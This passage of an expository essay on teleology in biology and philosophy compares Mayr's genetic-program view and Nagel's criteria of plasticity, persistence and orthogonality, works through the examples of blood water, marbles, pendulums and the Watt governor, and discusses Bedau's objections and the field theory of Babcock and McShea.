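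A computer is different because an engineer can often print out its program and read it. Nagel's point was about the state of biology, and how far it applies varies from case to case. Biologists can now determine a thrush's entire DNA sequence, but nobody can read through it and identify the part that directs the bird to Central America.

In his 1980 review, Suppes remarked that the program view and the system-property view are consistent. To combine them, Mayr would have had to accept that the program is only one possible explanation of goal-directedness.

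### Is the genome a program?

These replies help Mayr only if organisms have programs. His main candidate was the genome, the whole of an organism's DNA, and the answers to the early questions are clearly yes. The genome is material, it exists before the embryo develops, and it holds coded information in a strict sense, since the order of the chemical units in a gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein. The dispute is about whether a code for proteins amounts to a program for developing into a frog or flying to Central America.

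The strongest early support came from the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who, like Mayr, began to write of a genetic program in 1961. They had worked out how bacteria switch genes on and off. Some genes, which they called regulators, have products that control whether the cell uses other genes. Nahas quotes their conclusion that the genome contains not only a series of blueprints but also "a coordinated program of protein synthesis" and the means of controlling its execution. This is very close to what Mayr asked for in question 5. In 1971 Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, went further and compared DNA to Aristotle's unmoved mover, because it creates form and development without being changed. Mayr quoted the comparison with approval.

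At a meeting in 1956, the biologist David Nanney had already distinguished two ideas of what DNA does: it could be a "master molecule" that directs the cell, or a store of information that the whole cell draws on. According to Nahas, the historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller argued that Jacob and Monod did much to settle the matter in favor of the first view. Cybernetics had treated regulation as the work of a whole system, but after Jacob and Monod, biologists increasingly attributed it to genes.

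Jacob was more careful about the comparison than Mayr. He likened the genetic material of an egg to the magnetic tape of a computer, but he called the program a model that biologists had borrowed. He also stressed that people can alter a computer program in light of its results, whereas an animal's experience does not change its DNA sequence. According to Vitale, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later complained that biologists use the word "program" very loosely, often based on vague analogies with computers.

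Okasha considers it "highly doubtful" that the genome is a program controlling development, physiology and behavior, and cites the developmental biologist Stuart Newman in support. Okasha also draws on Keller and the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert for the claim that the genome reacts to its surroundings and is not a fixed store of instructions. Which genes a cell uses often depends on triggers from outside. Vitale gives the example of methylation, in which small chemical groups attach to DNA and can silence a gene. Signals that affect methylation can come from the part of the cell outside the nucleus, from neighboring cells in a young embryo, or from the environment. Vitale concludes that such findings overturn much of the Darwinian framework, a much stronger claim than the argument about programs needs.

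A genome that reacts to signals can still be a program. Most computer programs react to what happens while they run, and "make this enzyme if that sugar is present" is still an instruction. Okasha's narrower point is harder to answer. Mayr said that the program initiates the process, which is hard to reconcile with genes that become active only in response to a signal. Mayr could withdraw that claim, since a program can determine where a process is going without starting it.

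A deeper problem is why the genome alone should count as the program controlling development, when the rest of the egg and the surroundings also affect how the embryo turns out. Okasha accuses Mayr of favoring genetic causes over environmental ones from the start. Mayr's best defense is specificity. A duck's egg and a hen's egg in the same incubator produce a duck and a hen, so the warmth cannot explain the difference between the birds. This defense is weaker when applied to the rest of the egg, because the two eggs differ in more than their DNA.

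Mayr also had an answer to the objection about the rest of the egg. He wrote that a single large molecule is not a program, and that programs consist of combinations of molecules and other organic components. He also quoted the cell biologist E. B. Wilson as a forerunner of his view. In 1925, Wilson attributed the orderly division of an egg to an "underlying organization" that exists before the division begins. If the program includes that whole organization, the objection no longer applies. But then Mayr is explaining goal-directedness by how a system's parts are organized, which is Nagel's theory. To remain distinct from it, the program view needs some identifiable part of the system that contains instructions for the other parts to carry out.

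The remaining problem is that the genome contains no blueprint. Genes specify proteins and affect when and where cells make them, but no stretch of a tadpole's DNA corresponds to the shape of a frog as an architect's drawing corresponds to a house. The genome looks more like a set of instructions that leads to an outcome without describing it. If question 5 were relaxed to ask only for instructions, the genome could reasonably be called a program, but Mayr could no longer say that the goal itself is coded in it. To discover the goal, one would have to see what the instructions produce as well as read them.

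### Representing the goal instead

Okasha proposes to keep the part of Mayr's theory that a recipe lacks, which is a representation of the outcome. On this proposal, a process is goal-directed when it arises partly from an inner state that represents the outcome and that state is essential to explaining how the process works. The representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to animals and to parts of their nervous systems, and Okasha thinks philosophers such as Nicholas Shea have made good progress in saying what such representations are.

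In the simplest case, a system has one state that represents the goal and another that registers its present condition. The system compares the two and acts to reduce the difference. This resembles the feedback described in the 1943 paper, but here a state inside the system represents the goal, and that state can remain when the thing it represents has gone. The salmon can therefore be goal-directed even though its stream has dried up, provided that some state of its brain represents the stream.

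Okasha gives two reasons for preferring representations to programs. First, biologists need the notion of representation anyway, and it is less problematic than the notion of an internal program. Second, a person's conscious idea of a goal is one kind of representation, which explains why deliberate human action belongs with other goal-directed behavior. Mayr had no easy way to explain this.

The proposal must be applied carefully, because behavior can suggest a representation that is not there. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the ground before they set out. Okasha describes experiments indicating that they do not plan. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction by a simple rule that depends on whether it sees horizontal lines, and in its natural surroundings this rule leads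 it to the prey. A researcher who credited the spider with a mental map would be mistaken. The spider might still represent the prey itself, but the detour alone does not show this.

Development is the most difficult case, because the tadpole's genome would presumably have to represent the frog. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent the traits they help to produce, but Okasha acknowledges that this is more controversial than the idea that brains represent the world. The missing blueprint is a worse problem for Okasha than for Mayr, because Mayr could appeal to the instructions and Okasha has given them up. If the processes that people call goal-directed turn out to have no inner representation in common, Okasha thinks we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind, a class whose members share something more than our habit of grouping them together. Mayr and Nagel would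 both have resisted that conclusion.

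## Testing for plasticity and persistence

Nagel wanted to recognize goal-directedness without first finding a program or a representation, so his first two criteria concern how a system behaves when its circumstances change. The philosopher Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that, for Nagel, behavior is plastic with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to prevent the goal state.

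*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) illustrates plasticity and persistence with a rat in a maze that has food at the center. The rat's behavior is plastic if it finds the food from whichever entrance the experimenter chooses. Its behavior is persistent if, when the experimenter blocks a passage it is about to take, it finds another way round or climbs over the obstacle.

### One criterion without the other

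The striking snake from the 1943 paper is plastic but not persistent. It can hit a frog to its left or its right, using a different movement for each. But the strike is too fast to correct, so the snake misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun. An experimenter who varied only the frog's initial position would not discover that the snake lacks persistence.

Systems that are persistent but not plastic are harder to find. If a gust of wind knocks a system off course and it still reaches its goal, it has taken a different path than it otherwise would have, which is a small amount of plasticity. The closest case may be a tram that runs from one depot along a single track, with a motor that works harder against a headwind. The tram would be plastic only if different motor currents counted as different paths.

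Tests of plasticity and persistence can also overlap, which can mislead testers. A marble halfway up the side of a bowl rolls down the same way whether someone released it there or flicked it there. In a system like this, a push only creates another starting position, so trying ten starting positions and ten pushes amounts to twenty trials of the same test. A separate test of persistence needs disturbances that no starting position could imitate, such as a new obstacle, a steady force or damage to a part.

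### What Nagel took from Braithwaite and Sommerhoff

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite wrote about plasticity before Nagel did, but made different distinctions. According to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Braithwaite distinguished plasticity from "variancy" in 1953. For Braithwaite, plasticity meant having more than one way to reach a goal and trying another if one fails. Variancy meant reaching the goal under a wide variety of initial and background conditions, as a homing torpedo can hit a ship in different weather and despite the ship's evasive action.

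Nagel's definition of plasticity includes reaching a goal from different starting positions, which Braithwaite classed as variancy. When a rat tries a new route because the old one is blocked, Braithwaite would have called the behavior plastic, but Nagel would also count it as evidence of persistence. What a writer means by calling an animal's behavior plastic therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

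Sommerhoff's main contribution was the concept of directive correlation. A response is directively correlated with the circumstances if it leads to the goal in those circumstances, and if different circumstances would have brought a different response that also led to the goal. A single success cannot establish this, because it does not show what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, a torpedo that hits a ship may have been running straight when the ship happened to cross its path.

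### Nagel's formal account

Nagel (1961) gave a more formal analysis in chapter 12 of *The structure of science*, "Mechanistic explanation and organismic biology". Braithwaite's examples were rats and torpedoes, but Nagel concentrated on bodies that regulate themselves, and his analysis is easiest to follow for a system that keeps itself in some state.

Nagel divided the system into parts and described the condition of each part by a state variable. In a simplified notation, let *A*, *B* and *C* be the state variables of three parts that affect whether the system is in its goal state, *G*. Suppose the environment stays constant and the system is in *G* when the variables have the values *a*₀, *b*₀ and *c*₀.

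Suppose *A* changes to *a*₁. This change is a primary variation if it would take the system out of *G* with *B* and *C* still at *b*₀ and *c*₀. The system is organized toward *G* if *B*, *C* or both then change in a way that compensates, so that the new values together again give *G*. This must hold for a range of values of *A*, not just one. Outside that range, *B* and *C* may be unable to change enough. If the environment can vary too, we can treat its condition as another variable.

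The condition about *B* and *C* staying the same matters. Repainting the maze walls would not have kept the rat from its food, so a rat that finds the food after the repainting has not compensated for anything. Kodaj makes a similar point about gravity. Nothing can shield the Earth from the Sun's pull, so it would be empty to say that the pull persists despite obstacles.

In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher Garson describes the general idea that a goal-directed system can bring a variable to a particular value, or keep it within a range, because its parts compensate for disturbances. For a journey, *G* can be the state of being on course. A migrating thrush leaves *G* when a crosswind pushes it sideways and returns to *G* when it changes its heading.

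### Water in the blood

Nagel's standard example was the system that keeps human blood at about 90% water. If the proportion falls well below this, the muscles release water into the blood faster, and if it rises well above, the kidneys remove water faster. (The figure of 90% is about right for plasma, the liquid part of the blood. Whole blood contains less water, but this does not affect Nagel's argument.)

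Suppose, for illustration, that a person's plasma weighs 3,000 grams, of which 2,700 grams is water, and that the system is in *G* while the proportion of water is between 89.5% and 90.5%. Let *A* be the extra water entering from outside, *B* the extra water the kidneys remove, and *C* the extra water the muscles release, each measured relative to its usual amount. The usual amounts cancel out, so the plasma then contains 2,700 + *A* − *B* + *C* grams of water, along with 300 grams of other substances. The system is therefore in *G* when the water weighs between about 2,557 and 2,858 grams.

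The person drinks, and 300 grams of water enters the plasma. If *B* and *C* stayed at zero, the plasma would contain 3,000 grams of water out of 3,300, or 90.9%, which is outside *G*. The drink is therefore a primary variation. Suppose the kidneys remove half of the remaining surplus each hour and the muscles do not react.

| Hours after the drink | Water in the plasma | Proportion of water | Proportion if the kidneys did not respond |
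|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 g | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 2,850 g | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 2,775 g | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 2,738 g | 90.1% | 90.9% |

The system is just back inside *G* after an hour. If the person had instead lost 300 grams of water by sweating, the proportion would have fallen to 88.9%, and the muscles could have raised it to 89.7% by releasing 200 grams. So the system can reach *G* from above or below, using different parts, which makes it plastic as well as persistent.

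The system's persistence has limits. Suppose the kidneys can remove at most 800 grams of extra water an hour. If 1,000 grams enters the plasma every hour, the surplus grows by at least 200 grams an hour, and the system leaves *G* within the first hour. This failure does not show that the system lacked a goal, because Nagel's definition requires adjustment only within limits, which the test should identify.

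### A procedure

The definitions can be turned into a series of trials:

1. Decide what belongs to the system and which state is the candidate goal, and write both down before testing.
2. Start the system from widely different states and record whether it reaches the candidate goal.
3. Disturb it partway, in several different ways.
4. Increase each disturbance until the system no longer recovers.
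5. Disable the part that seems to make the corrections, and repeat the same trials.

In step 3, the tester should record both whether the system reaches its goal and whether its behavior changes in a way that would normally help. A thrush that dies before reaching its goal still had one, but many definitions assume success, which Garson calls the "problem of goal-failure". A rat that tries one passage after another in a maze with no open route to the food is still adjusting its behavior. Bedau likewise notes that such accounts require only that a system fluctuate around its goal or get progressively closer to it.

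Step 4 gives a range, and Nagel set no minimum for its width. Saying that a person's body can cope with 800 grams of extra water an hour is more informative than just calling it persistent. The ranges also allow comparisons between systems, since one may recover from large disturbances of a single kind and another from small disturbances of many kinds.

Step 5 is needed because a system can reach a state reliably without correcting anything. In a small maze, a clockwork toy that turns at random whenever it hits a wall will eventually reach the center from every entrance. Suppose a rat finds the food within two minutes in 18 out of 20 trials, but in only 4 out of 20 when it can't smell. This suggests the rat was using smell to correct its course. If it still succeeded in 17 trials without smell, the tester would have to look for another explanation, such as memory, or consider whether the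 maze was so easy that wandering would be enough.

A backup mechanism can make step 5 misleading. Garson cites Hull's point that if the kidneys fail to remove excess water, sweating may do so, although no single feedback loop clearly controls both. A tester who disabled only the kidneys might see the water content recover anyway and wrongly conclude that the kidneys had played no part in the earlier trials. The recovery would be further evidence of plasticity, because the system reached the same state by another route.

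### How the tests go wrong

The most common mistake is to try too few kinds of disturbance. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she reaches over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If the egg wobbles, she steadies it with sideways movements, so someone who tested her only with wobbles would conclude that she persistently pursues the goal of getting the egg back. But in experiments published in 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away partway through, and the goose went on drawing her bill back to the nest.

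The result of a test for persistence depends partly on how long the observer keeps watching. If an egg slips away while a goose is rolling it back to her nest, she may finish the movement without it, settle on the nest, notice the egg and start again. She does not correct for the loss within one movement, but she may do so over several minutes.

Testers can also choose the wrong level of detail. Behaviorists often studied animals in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that automatically records each press. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* points out, the apparatus does not record how the animal gets to the lever or that it may use different paws at different times. This variety is evidence of plasticity.

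Too much detail causes the opposite problem. Woodfield objected that we can make any process look plastic by distinguishing its starting states finely enough. Kodaj imagines a defective rat that finds the food from only one entrance. If we count two starting states as different whenever they differ by a single molecule, this rat succeeds from a vast number of them. Kodaj replies that we should describe the starting states, the process and the end state at the same level of detail. This prevents the trick but doesn't determine which level to use. A practical rule is to choose starting states that require different behavior for the system to succeed. Two entrances then count as different starting states because the rat needs a different route from each, while states that differ only by the position of one molecule count as the same.

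Another mistake is to describe the goal so broadly that almost anything would reach it. Kodaj argues that a waterfall is neither plastic nor persistent, because if someone diverts the river upstream, the water will not curve back to fall over the same cliff. That is right if the candidate goal is falling over that cliff. But if the goal is reaching lower ground, the river easily passes both tests. It will flow downhill from almost any source, and if someone dams it, the water may rise until it spills over or flows around the dam. To avoid this mistake, the tester should state in advance which outcomes would count as missing the goal, and check that they are physically possible in the trials. Choosing between two equally specific goals that a system reaches together is a separate problem.

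Finally, a tester can get almost any answer by moving the boundary of the system, so the boundary should stay the same in every trial. It should include whatever makes the corrections and leave out whatever applies the disturbances. The blood, for example, is part of a persistent system only when we include the kidneys and muscles, which make the corrections. A remote-controlled boat with a fixed rudder setting is not persistent by itself, because it drifts off course in a crosswind. If its operator brings it back, the persistent system is the boat and operator together.

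### The marble in the bowl

A system can show plasticity and persistence without seeming to have a goal, and better trials will not remove this problem. A marble in a bowl, for example, reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a flick. Bedau calls a system that tends toward a steady state an equilibrium system. Another example is a pendulum that settles again after gusts of wind. We can't exclude all equilibrium systems, because they include the one that regulates water in the blood.

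Kodaj denies that the marble is persistent. If the inside of the bowl had barriers like a maze, the marble would get stuck on its way down, whereas a rat would look for another route. Kodaj thinks of a disturbance as an obstacle that the system has to get around, but Bedau thinks of it as a force that pushes the system away from its goal, and the marble recovers from pushes.

Kodaj's test reveals a real difference between marbles and rats, but it is too strict to defend Nagel's account. A marble can roll around a small peg, and a rat also fails if the barriers are good enough, so the difference is partly one of degree. More seriously, a heating system with a single boiler has no other way to reach its goal if the boiler fails, and Nagel wanted his account to cover such self-regulating inanimate systems.

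Disabling the correcting part does not distinguish the bowl from the kidneys either. Bedau points out that if we shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, the marble no longer returns to the bottom. The sides therefore pass step 5 just as the kidneys do.

One could accept the result and say that the marble has a goal, but Nagel saw that "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and be superfluous. One could instead say that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau replies that undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give it a goal.

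The marble and the kidneys even follow the same kind of rule. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force pushing the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance from the lowest point, and in the example above, the kidneys removed water in proportion to the surplus. Nagel therefore looked for the difference in how the variables are related and added the requirement of orthogonality.

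## Testing for orthogonality

Nagel thought that the kidneys belong to a goal-directed system and a marble in a bowl does not, because hormones connect the water content of the blood to the work of the kidneys, while gravity and the slope of the bowl push a displaced marble back. He tried to capture this difference with a condition on the variables that govern a system's behavior. As Bedau reports it, the variables must be orthogonal, or independent, meaning that within certain limits the value of one variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. This condition is unrelated to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

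In 1961 Nagel introduced the independence condition partly as a routine precaution against redundant descriptions. The marble's height above the bottom of the bowl, for example, depends on its distance from the center, so listing both as variables would count one fact twice. But Nagel also relied on the condition to exclude pendulums and marbles, which is much harder. Okasha finds the requirement "somewhat obscure". The obscurity is mostly about which variables have to be independent of which.

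### The marble and the governor

A 10-gram marble weighs about 0.1 newton. Near the bottom of a bowl, the force pushing it back toward the center is its weight times its distance from the center, divided by the radius of the bowl's curve. If the radius is 10 cm, the force is about 0.01 newton when the marble is 1 cm off center and about 0.02 newton when it is 2 cm off. The force cannot be 0.03 newton at 1 cm with this marble and this bowl. The two variables are not independent, because the displacement determines the force.

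Nagel contrasted such cases with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and the spreading arms partly close the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Suppose a mechanic disconnects the governor from the engine. The engine can now run at 60 turns a minute while the governor's arms hang straight down, or while the mechanic holds them out at any angle. The speed of the engine and the spread of the arms are independent until someone connects the two machines, after which each speed produces a particular spread.

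The comparison depends on choosing the right variables. A marble 1 cm off center can be at rest or moving at almost any speed, so its position and velocity are independent, and both affect where it goes next. In the governor, the laws of mechanics connect the spread of the arms to the speed of their own spindle. Arms 30 cm long settle at about 34° from the vertical at 60 turns a minute and at just over 52° at 70. With these pairs of variables, the marble would pass the test and the governor would fail. To get Nagel's result, one variable has to measure the departure from the goal state and the other the correction.

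### Woodfield's criticism

Woodfield pointed out that, even with those variables, the condition seems to exclude the systems it was meant to include. In a working system, corrections depend on disturbances. Kidneys that were equally likely to remove 20 grams of water or 600, whatever the surplus, would not be regulating anything. Similarly, once the governor is connected, the spread of its arms depends on the engine's speed, and the engine would be useless if it didn't.

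Nagel accepted the point and amended the condition in 1977 to require that the disturbing and correcting variables be independent apart from the balance the system itself brings about. He argued that the governor meets this condition because, when it is not attached to the engine, no known law of nature connects the engine's speed with the spread of the governor's arms. If there were such a law, he added, the engine and governor would not count as directed toward a steady speed.

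The amended condition concerns what would happen if the parts were disconnected, and disease sometimes disconnects them in an organism. The hormone vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water, and some lung tumors release it however dilute the blood is. The patient's kidneys then keep retaining water even though the blood is already too dilute. Very dilute blood is therefore compatible with high water retention, which shows that the usual connection between the two comes from the organization of a healthy body.

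Nagel's test refers to "known" laws, so its result depends on what scientists know. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. A tester who knew no mechanics might judge the marble's position and the force on it to be independent, and would have to withdraw that judgment later. But goal-directedness itself need not depend on human knowledge. We can say that independence depends on the actual laws of nature, and that the known laws are our best evidence of them.

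### Bedau's six readings

Bedau tried six ways of specifying which variables must be independent, and concluded that none separates systems with goals from systems without. The main example of a system with a goal was the blood-water system, and the examples without goals were the marble and three modified pendulums. The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon, and gravity changes slightly as the balloon rises and sinks. The magnetic pendulum has a steel bob that swings above a magnet.

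The table gives Bedau's verdicts on whether each system meets each condition. A satisfactory condition would have "no" in the first three columns and "yes" in the last.

| Condition | Marble | Rubber and balloon pendulums | Magnetic pendulum | Blood-water system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least two independent variables govern the system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. At least two independent restoring forces govern it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
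| 3. Those restoring forces are also coordinated | No | No | No | No |
| 4. The disturbing variables are independent of the restoring ones | No | No | No | No |
| 5. They are independent apart from the balance the system creates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The causal link between them is not simple and direct | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The argument against condition 1 succeeds. Temperature and gravity are independent variables, and both affect the rubber pendulum, but making a pendulum's length vary doesn't give it a goal. Air resistance also affects nearly every real pendulum, and a bowl with a marble in it might be floating on a pond, so condition 1 excludes only idealized systems that nothing else disturbs.

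Condition 2 is meant to exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums because only gravity returns them to rest. The magnetic pendulum has gravity and a magnet, which Bedau counts as two independent restoring forces. But the bob's position at any given moment fixes the pull of both, so they are not independent in Nagel's sense. The same is true of the kidneys and muscles, since the water content of the blood sets the rate at which each works. A strict reading of "independent" excludes both systems and a looser one admits both, so condition 2 can't separate them. The condition also seems to exclude the Watt governor, which corrects the engine only by adjusting the steam.

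Condition 3 excludes the magnetic pendulum by requiring coordination. Bedau thinks it also excludes the blood-water system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. This is true of Nagel's simplified description, but less true of the body. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain both triggers the release of vasopressin and makes the person thirsty, which looks like coordination. The governor is again the better reason for rejecting condition 3, because it has only one means of correction and so has nothing to coordinate.

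Condition 4 is Nagel's requirement as Woodfield understood it, and condition 5 is the amended version. Bedau objects that the marble in the bowl meets condition 5. A shattered bowl no longer returns the marble to the center, so the balance between disturbance and correction depends on how the system is put together, as it does with the governor.

Condition 6, which comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, gives the right results for the marble, the blood, a guided missile, and a woodpecker looking for grubs. To show that complexity is not enough for goal-directedness, Bedau describes an absurd pendulum that has no goal, however complicated it becomes. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another. The apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber, a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles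 on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature.

This example does not quite test condition 6, which concerns the link between the disturbance and the correction. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band regardless of where the bob is. This complicates the link's surroundings but not the link itself, because at any moment the magnet still acts directly on a displaced bob. To complicate the link, one could have a camera detect the bob's position and signal a motor to push the bob back. But this pendulum would have a feedback device, and many people would say it has a goal. Bedau is right that adding parts at random achieves nothing, but it doesn't follow that no addition could make a difference, and adding a governor to a steam engine apparently does.

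### Can Nagel answer the shattered bowl?

The shattered bowl is the most serious of these objections because it is aimed at Nagel's final version. One reply is that breaking a bowl is quite different from disconnecting a governor. After the mechanic takes the governor off, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, and each can vary without the other. After the bowl breaks, the marble still has a position on the table, but there is no restoring force left to vary.

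Bedau could answer this by replacing the bowl with one of a different radius. At 1 cm from the center, the restoring force on the marble is about 0.02 newton in a bowl with a radius of 5 cm, and about 0.005 newton in one with a radius of 20 cm. The laws of nature therefore allow many different forces at the same displacement, and the bowl's shape determines which one acts. The marble's behavior, like the governor's, depends on both law and structure. Nagel defended the distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in special structures, but the distinction is not enough to exclude the marble.

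A better reply starts from Nagel's 1961 formal analysis, in which the variables describe the condition of parts, and one part has to compensate for a change in another. When an engine speeds up, the governor's arms spread and the valve moves. A marble displaced from the center of a bowl returns without any change in the bowl. Since no other part has compensated, the marble fails this analysis whether or not the variables are independent. It passes only if one treats the restoring force as though it were the condition of a part.

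The three pendulums fail for the same reason. The magnet doesn't change when the bob moves. The rubber band and the balloon do change, but not in order to make up for a displacement or in a way that would do so. This suggests a practical form of the test:

1. Find a part whose condition changes when the system departs from the candidate goal state.
2. Check that this change helps to bring the system back.
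3. Disconnect the part, or find a case in which it is disconnected, and check that its condition can then vary whatever the rest of the system is doing.

Other theorists in Nagel's tradition excluded the marble by requiring negative feedback. Tugby thinks this requirement complements Nagel's condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables depend on one another by law. On this view, feedback is a mechanism that provides the independence Nagel described abstractly. Garson, whom Tugby quotes, similarly observed that a ball is the same all the way through, whereas the standard examples of goal-directed systems have distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

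A drawback of the repaired test is that feedback also occurs in nature without organisms or engineers. About two billion years ago, nuclear reactions started by themselves in uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon. Water in the rock kept the chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons. As the rock heated up, the water boiled away, which made the reaction die down. When the rock cooled, water seeped back and the reaction resumed. In ordinary rock, any amount of water is compatible with any temperature below boiling. Oklo therefore passes the test at least as clearly as a simple thermostat, although hardly anyone would say that the rocks were trying to limit their output.

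Nagel might have accepted this result, since the reactor shares something with the governor that the marble lacks. Anyone who rejects it needs a different kind of condition.

### Whether the outcome has to be good for something

Bedau proposes that a system that keeps returning to some state is goal-directed only if doing so is of value to something. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the owners of a steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but nothing need be better off because the marble has come to rest.

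This differs from the view, which Bedau rejects, that people must take an interest in the outcome. Water is good for a plant whether or not anyone cares about the plant, because the plant can flourish or wither. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that water is good for it, since it has no interests of its own. The value involved is not moral, because water makes a plant better off without being just or fair to it.

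Bedau tests the proposal by adding value to the marble example without changing how the marble moves. In one case, a marble in a bowl is an animal's organ of balance. In another, people put a bowl and marble on a surface to find out how stable it is. In both cases, the marble now has a function and is at least part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the value makes the difference, not the surrounding system, because a solar system can also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

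Some animals have an organ much like the imaginary one. Shrimps keep their balance using sand grains that rest on sensitive hairs inside a small sac. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl got shrimps to take up iron filings in place of the sand, and found that he could make the shrimps tilt by bringing a magnet near. The filings went where the forces took them, while the shrimp adjusted its posture in response to misleading information about which way was down.

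The experiment suggests that staying upright is the shrimp's goal and not the grain's. The grain's function is to indicate the direction of gravity. Tugby makes the same distinction with coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to pursue goals. Bedau comes close to conceding this by saying that the marble's behavior has a goal-directed quality because it contributes to the animal's goals. In that case, the example shows that value can give a marble a function, but not that value was what the marble needed to have a goal.

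There also seem to be goal-directed systems that are of no value to anyone. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that pursued targets its designers never intended. If a torpedo turns around and chases the ship that fired it, correcting its course whenever the ship turns, it is hard to deny that the torpedo is now directed at that ship. Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have intended or believed the behavior to be of value. But the crew never intended the torpedo to chase their own ship. If their intention to hit a different ship is enough, the proposal no longer connects the goal with the outcome that is supposed to be valuable.

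Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why theorists like Nagel would not appeal to a system's designers in any case. These theorists hold that a system could be goal-directed even if it arose by accident, and they want to explain goals without relying on intentions, which are themselves directed at ends.

The proposal is also incomplete, because Bedau offers value as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Suppose a lake drains faster through its outlet whenever heavy rain raises its level, and its fish do best at the usual level. The lake keeps returning to a level that is good for the fish, yet few people would call it goal-directed. Something else must distinguish the lake's return to its usual level from the fish's regulation of the salt in their blood, which is also good for them. Nagel's idea that parts compensate for one another is an obvious candidate,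 so the proposal might work better as an addition to his account than as a replacement for it.

Adding value would make this a different kind of account, though. Nagel wanted to describe goal-directed systems in the same terms that physicists use, and a physicist can measure the level of a lake but not whether it is good for anything. If observers project values onto nature, as some philosophers believe, then on this account they would project goals too. Bedau replies that the proposal only links goals to value and leaves open what value is. Botanists also seem able to investigate whether a plant is healthy like any other question.

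### Goals as a matter of degree

Another response to the marble is to admit that it has a goal, but only to a slight degree. Nagel already accepted that systems can be more or less directively organized, depending on the range of changes they can compensate for. Tugby wonders why Nagel did not apply this to the marble, which returns to the center only from within its bowl, whereas a homing missile can deal with a much wider range of circumstances. Rosenblueth and Wiener were apparently willing to accept this response, since they cited a magnetic compass as a simple example of a system with a goal.

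Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree answers Nagel's worry that "goal-directed" would become superfluous if it applied to nearly everything. Every object has a temperature, but it is still useful to know which ones are hot. However, the range of disturbances a system can recover from is a poor measure of how goal-directed it is. A boulder in a kilometer-wide valley will roll back from much further away than a marble in a bowl, yet it seems no more goal-directed.

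Bedau also objects that a defective system would be directed toward the wrong goal. A governor fitted with the wrong linkage may hold an engine at 80 turns a minute when its owner wants 60. Measured by its behavior, the engine is then just as strongly directed toward 80 as it used to be toward 60. Nagel could accept this and say that the governor has a goal its owner doesn't want, just like the torpedo that turned around. But his account gives him no way to call the governor defective without referring to its function or to the people who use it.

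The paleobiologist Daniel McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock have built a theory of goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that direction always comes from a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing it directs. A bacterium swimming toward food is inside a chemical gradient, and a homing torpedo is inside the sound spreading from a ship. Because the field covers a large area, it can guide the bacterium from many starting points and redirect it after it hits a grain of sand. The theory therefore treats plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

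McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, add the example of a dung beetle, which must roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal it. The beetle uses the Milky Way to keep its direction on uneven ground. McShea and Babcock treat embryonic development similarly. A single cell has no information about its place in the body, but in an early fruit fly, molecular gradients extend across the whole embryo and guide the cells in forming segments.

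Mayr and Nagel both looked for the source of direction inside the system. Babcock and McShea think this is a mistake, because nothing inside the bacterium contains the information that there is more food to the left. They count gravity as a field too, so a marble in a bowl should be goal-directed to some degree. They would not see this as a problem, because they reject the assumptions that a thing either has goals or doesn't, and that only living things have them.

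However, the same field can direct different things toward different outcomes. A lamp attracts a moth and drives away a cockroach. A torpedo that steers toward the sound of a ship would turn away from it if an engineer reversed the connections to its rudder. The field provides information about where things are, but the internal mechanism of the insect or torpedo determines which of those things it approaches. Babcock and McShea agree that internal mechanisms are crucial, but they reserve the word "direction" for what the field does. The internal mechanism matters at least as much as the field for finding out what a system's goal is.

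The Watt governor also lacks an obvious enclosing field. The engine acts on the spindle through a belt or gears, and the arms act on the valve through rods. Babcock and McShea call such interactions between neighboring parts of similar size "lateral" and contrast them with direction by a field. They could say that the whole engine is the field for the parts inside it, but then nearly any machine would count as a field for its parts.

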